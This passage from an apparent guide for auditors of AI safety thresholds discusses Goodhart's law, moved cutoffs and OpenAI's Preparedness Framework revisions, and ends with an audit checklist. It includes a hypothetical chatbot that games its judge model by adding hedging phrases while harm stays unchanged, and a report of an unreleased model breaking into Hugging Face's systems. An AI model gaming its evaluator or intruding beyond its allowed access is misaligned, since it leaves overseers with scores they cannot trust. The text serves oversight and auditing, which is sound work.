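The danger of training against a test is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In Schuett and colleagues' survey, agreement that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law averaged 1.20.

Volkswagen's diesel cars, which McCaslin and colleagues mention as a warning, are an extreme case. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory because they wanted cleaner air. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and ran the pollution controls fully only while it lasted. The cars passed but polluted far more on the road. This was deliberate fraud, but test results can also differ from real-world harm when nobody intends to cheat.

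Suppose the invented team trains its chatbot to get low scores from the judge. Flags fall from 1,000 to 200 per 10,000 conversations, but the number of users harmed stays at 66. The chatbot has learned to write "I may be wrong, but" before agreeing that the neighbours are broadcasting the user's thoughts, and the judge scores answers with that phrase lower. The old calibration table no longer applies, because many conversations that would have scored 8 now score 5.

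To catch this, the team needs a test it never uses in training, such as a different judge model plus psychiatrists who read a random sample. If the training judge's scores improve but the psychiatrists' ratings don't, the chatbot has adapted to the judge. If both improve, the team still has to find out whether fewer users come to harm.

### Revising a cutoff or moving the line

Suppose the team has promised to delay any version with more than 5% of its conversations scoring 7 or above. A new version has 6%. Two days later, the team raises the cutoff to 8, which leaves 4% of conversations at or above it, and releases the chatbot.

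That could be a justified revision. Perhaps a new version of the judge scores every fixed transcript one point higher, so that an 8 now means what a 7 used to mean. Or perhaps the team just wanted to release the chatbot. The new cutoff is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to tell them apart from the records:

- dated copies of the old and new rules
- the evidence for the change, with the date on which the team obtained it
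- a log of who had seen which scores by then
- the results for the same conversations under both rules
- the names of those who approved the change, and any objections.

A good reason for revising a cutoff would also apply if the result had come out the other way. For example, if the judge has become stricter, the team should raise the cutoff even for a chatbot that had already passed. A team can legitimately discover that a threshold is badly worded after a result crosses it, since that is often when people first read it closely. The team can avoid most suspicion by applying the old cutoff to the current version and the new one from the next version on.

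#### OpenAI's revisions

Two versions of OpenAI's safety policy are public, so readers can compare them. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, had four levels of risk (Low, Medium, High and Critical). *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, kept only High and Critical and no longer covered persuasion.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the two remaining levels correspond to specific commitments. The company also argues that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and says it will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

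In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi finds that argument unconvincing and points out that the old Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. The post also defends the lower levels because they helped readers see how far a model had moved towards danger, even though everyone accepted the release of Medium-risk models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favourable. It describes the new structure as more sensible, but objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks.

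Dropping Low and Medium removed an early warning but probably few actual restrictions. Dropping persuasion was more serious, because it meant that no persuasion score, however high, could trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI gave its reasons and published the text, which is much better than making the change silently. But a reader would also need the latest persuasion results at the time, measured against the old levels, to rule out that OpenAI dropped the category for convenience.

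The 2025 revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company's conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. A public record would be essential because the adjustment would respond to competition rather than to new evidence about what a score means.

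On 18 August 2026, while OpenAI was still assessing Astra, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it was doing the rewrite because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That is a reasonable reason to rewrite the framework, but a company that wanted looser limits could give the same one.

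The sequence so far is reassuring because OpenAI paused some of its training and designated Astra as Critical under the existing text, without waiting for a new definition. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave a later model the same rating in November. Once a new text exists, the obvious test is to apply both versions to Astra's results. If Astra no longer counts as Critical under the new one, OpenAI should explain what it has learned about the danger since September.

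It also matters who applies the thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders would have less need to know which account is right if an independent body checked the evaluation results.

### A checklist for an auditor

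The auditor should answer each question from a document, not from the team's memory. If no document answers a question, the auditor should write "not shown" and weaken the claim accordingly.

| Question | Record to ask for |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the rule? | Number, scale, unit scored, judge version, prompt, and what follows a flag |
| Where did the number come from? | The earliest document that gives it, with any reason |
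| When did the team fix it? | Registered plan, list of all plans filed, and date of the first scoring run |
| Is the score reliable? | Repeated runs and human labels, including cases near the cutoff |
| Does the verdict depend on the exact cutoff? | Counts at every score and results one point either side |
| Has anyone compared the score with harm? | Definition of the outcome, follow-up data and intervals, or a statement that there are none |
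| Whom does the result cover? | Sampling method, dates, exclusions and dropouts |
| Who decided how bad each error is? | The cost ratio, who set it and whom they consulted |
| Do the headline and summary match the basis? | Each public claim beside the evidence for it |
| Did anyone train the model against this test? | Training records and results on a test kept out of training |
| What has changed since the last calibration? | Log of new judges, users and safeguards, and the date of the next review |
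| Has harm followed scores below the cutoff? | Incident log with scores, and the number expected |
| Has the team moved the cutoff? | Both versions, the dated reason, who had seen the scores, and results under each |
| Could the auditor have reported bad news? | Terms of access, payment and the right to publish |
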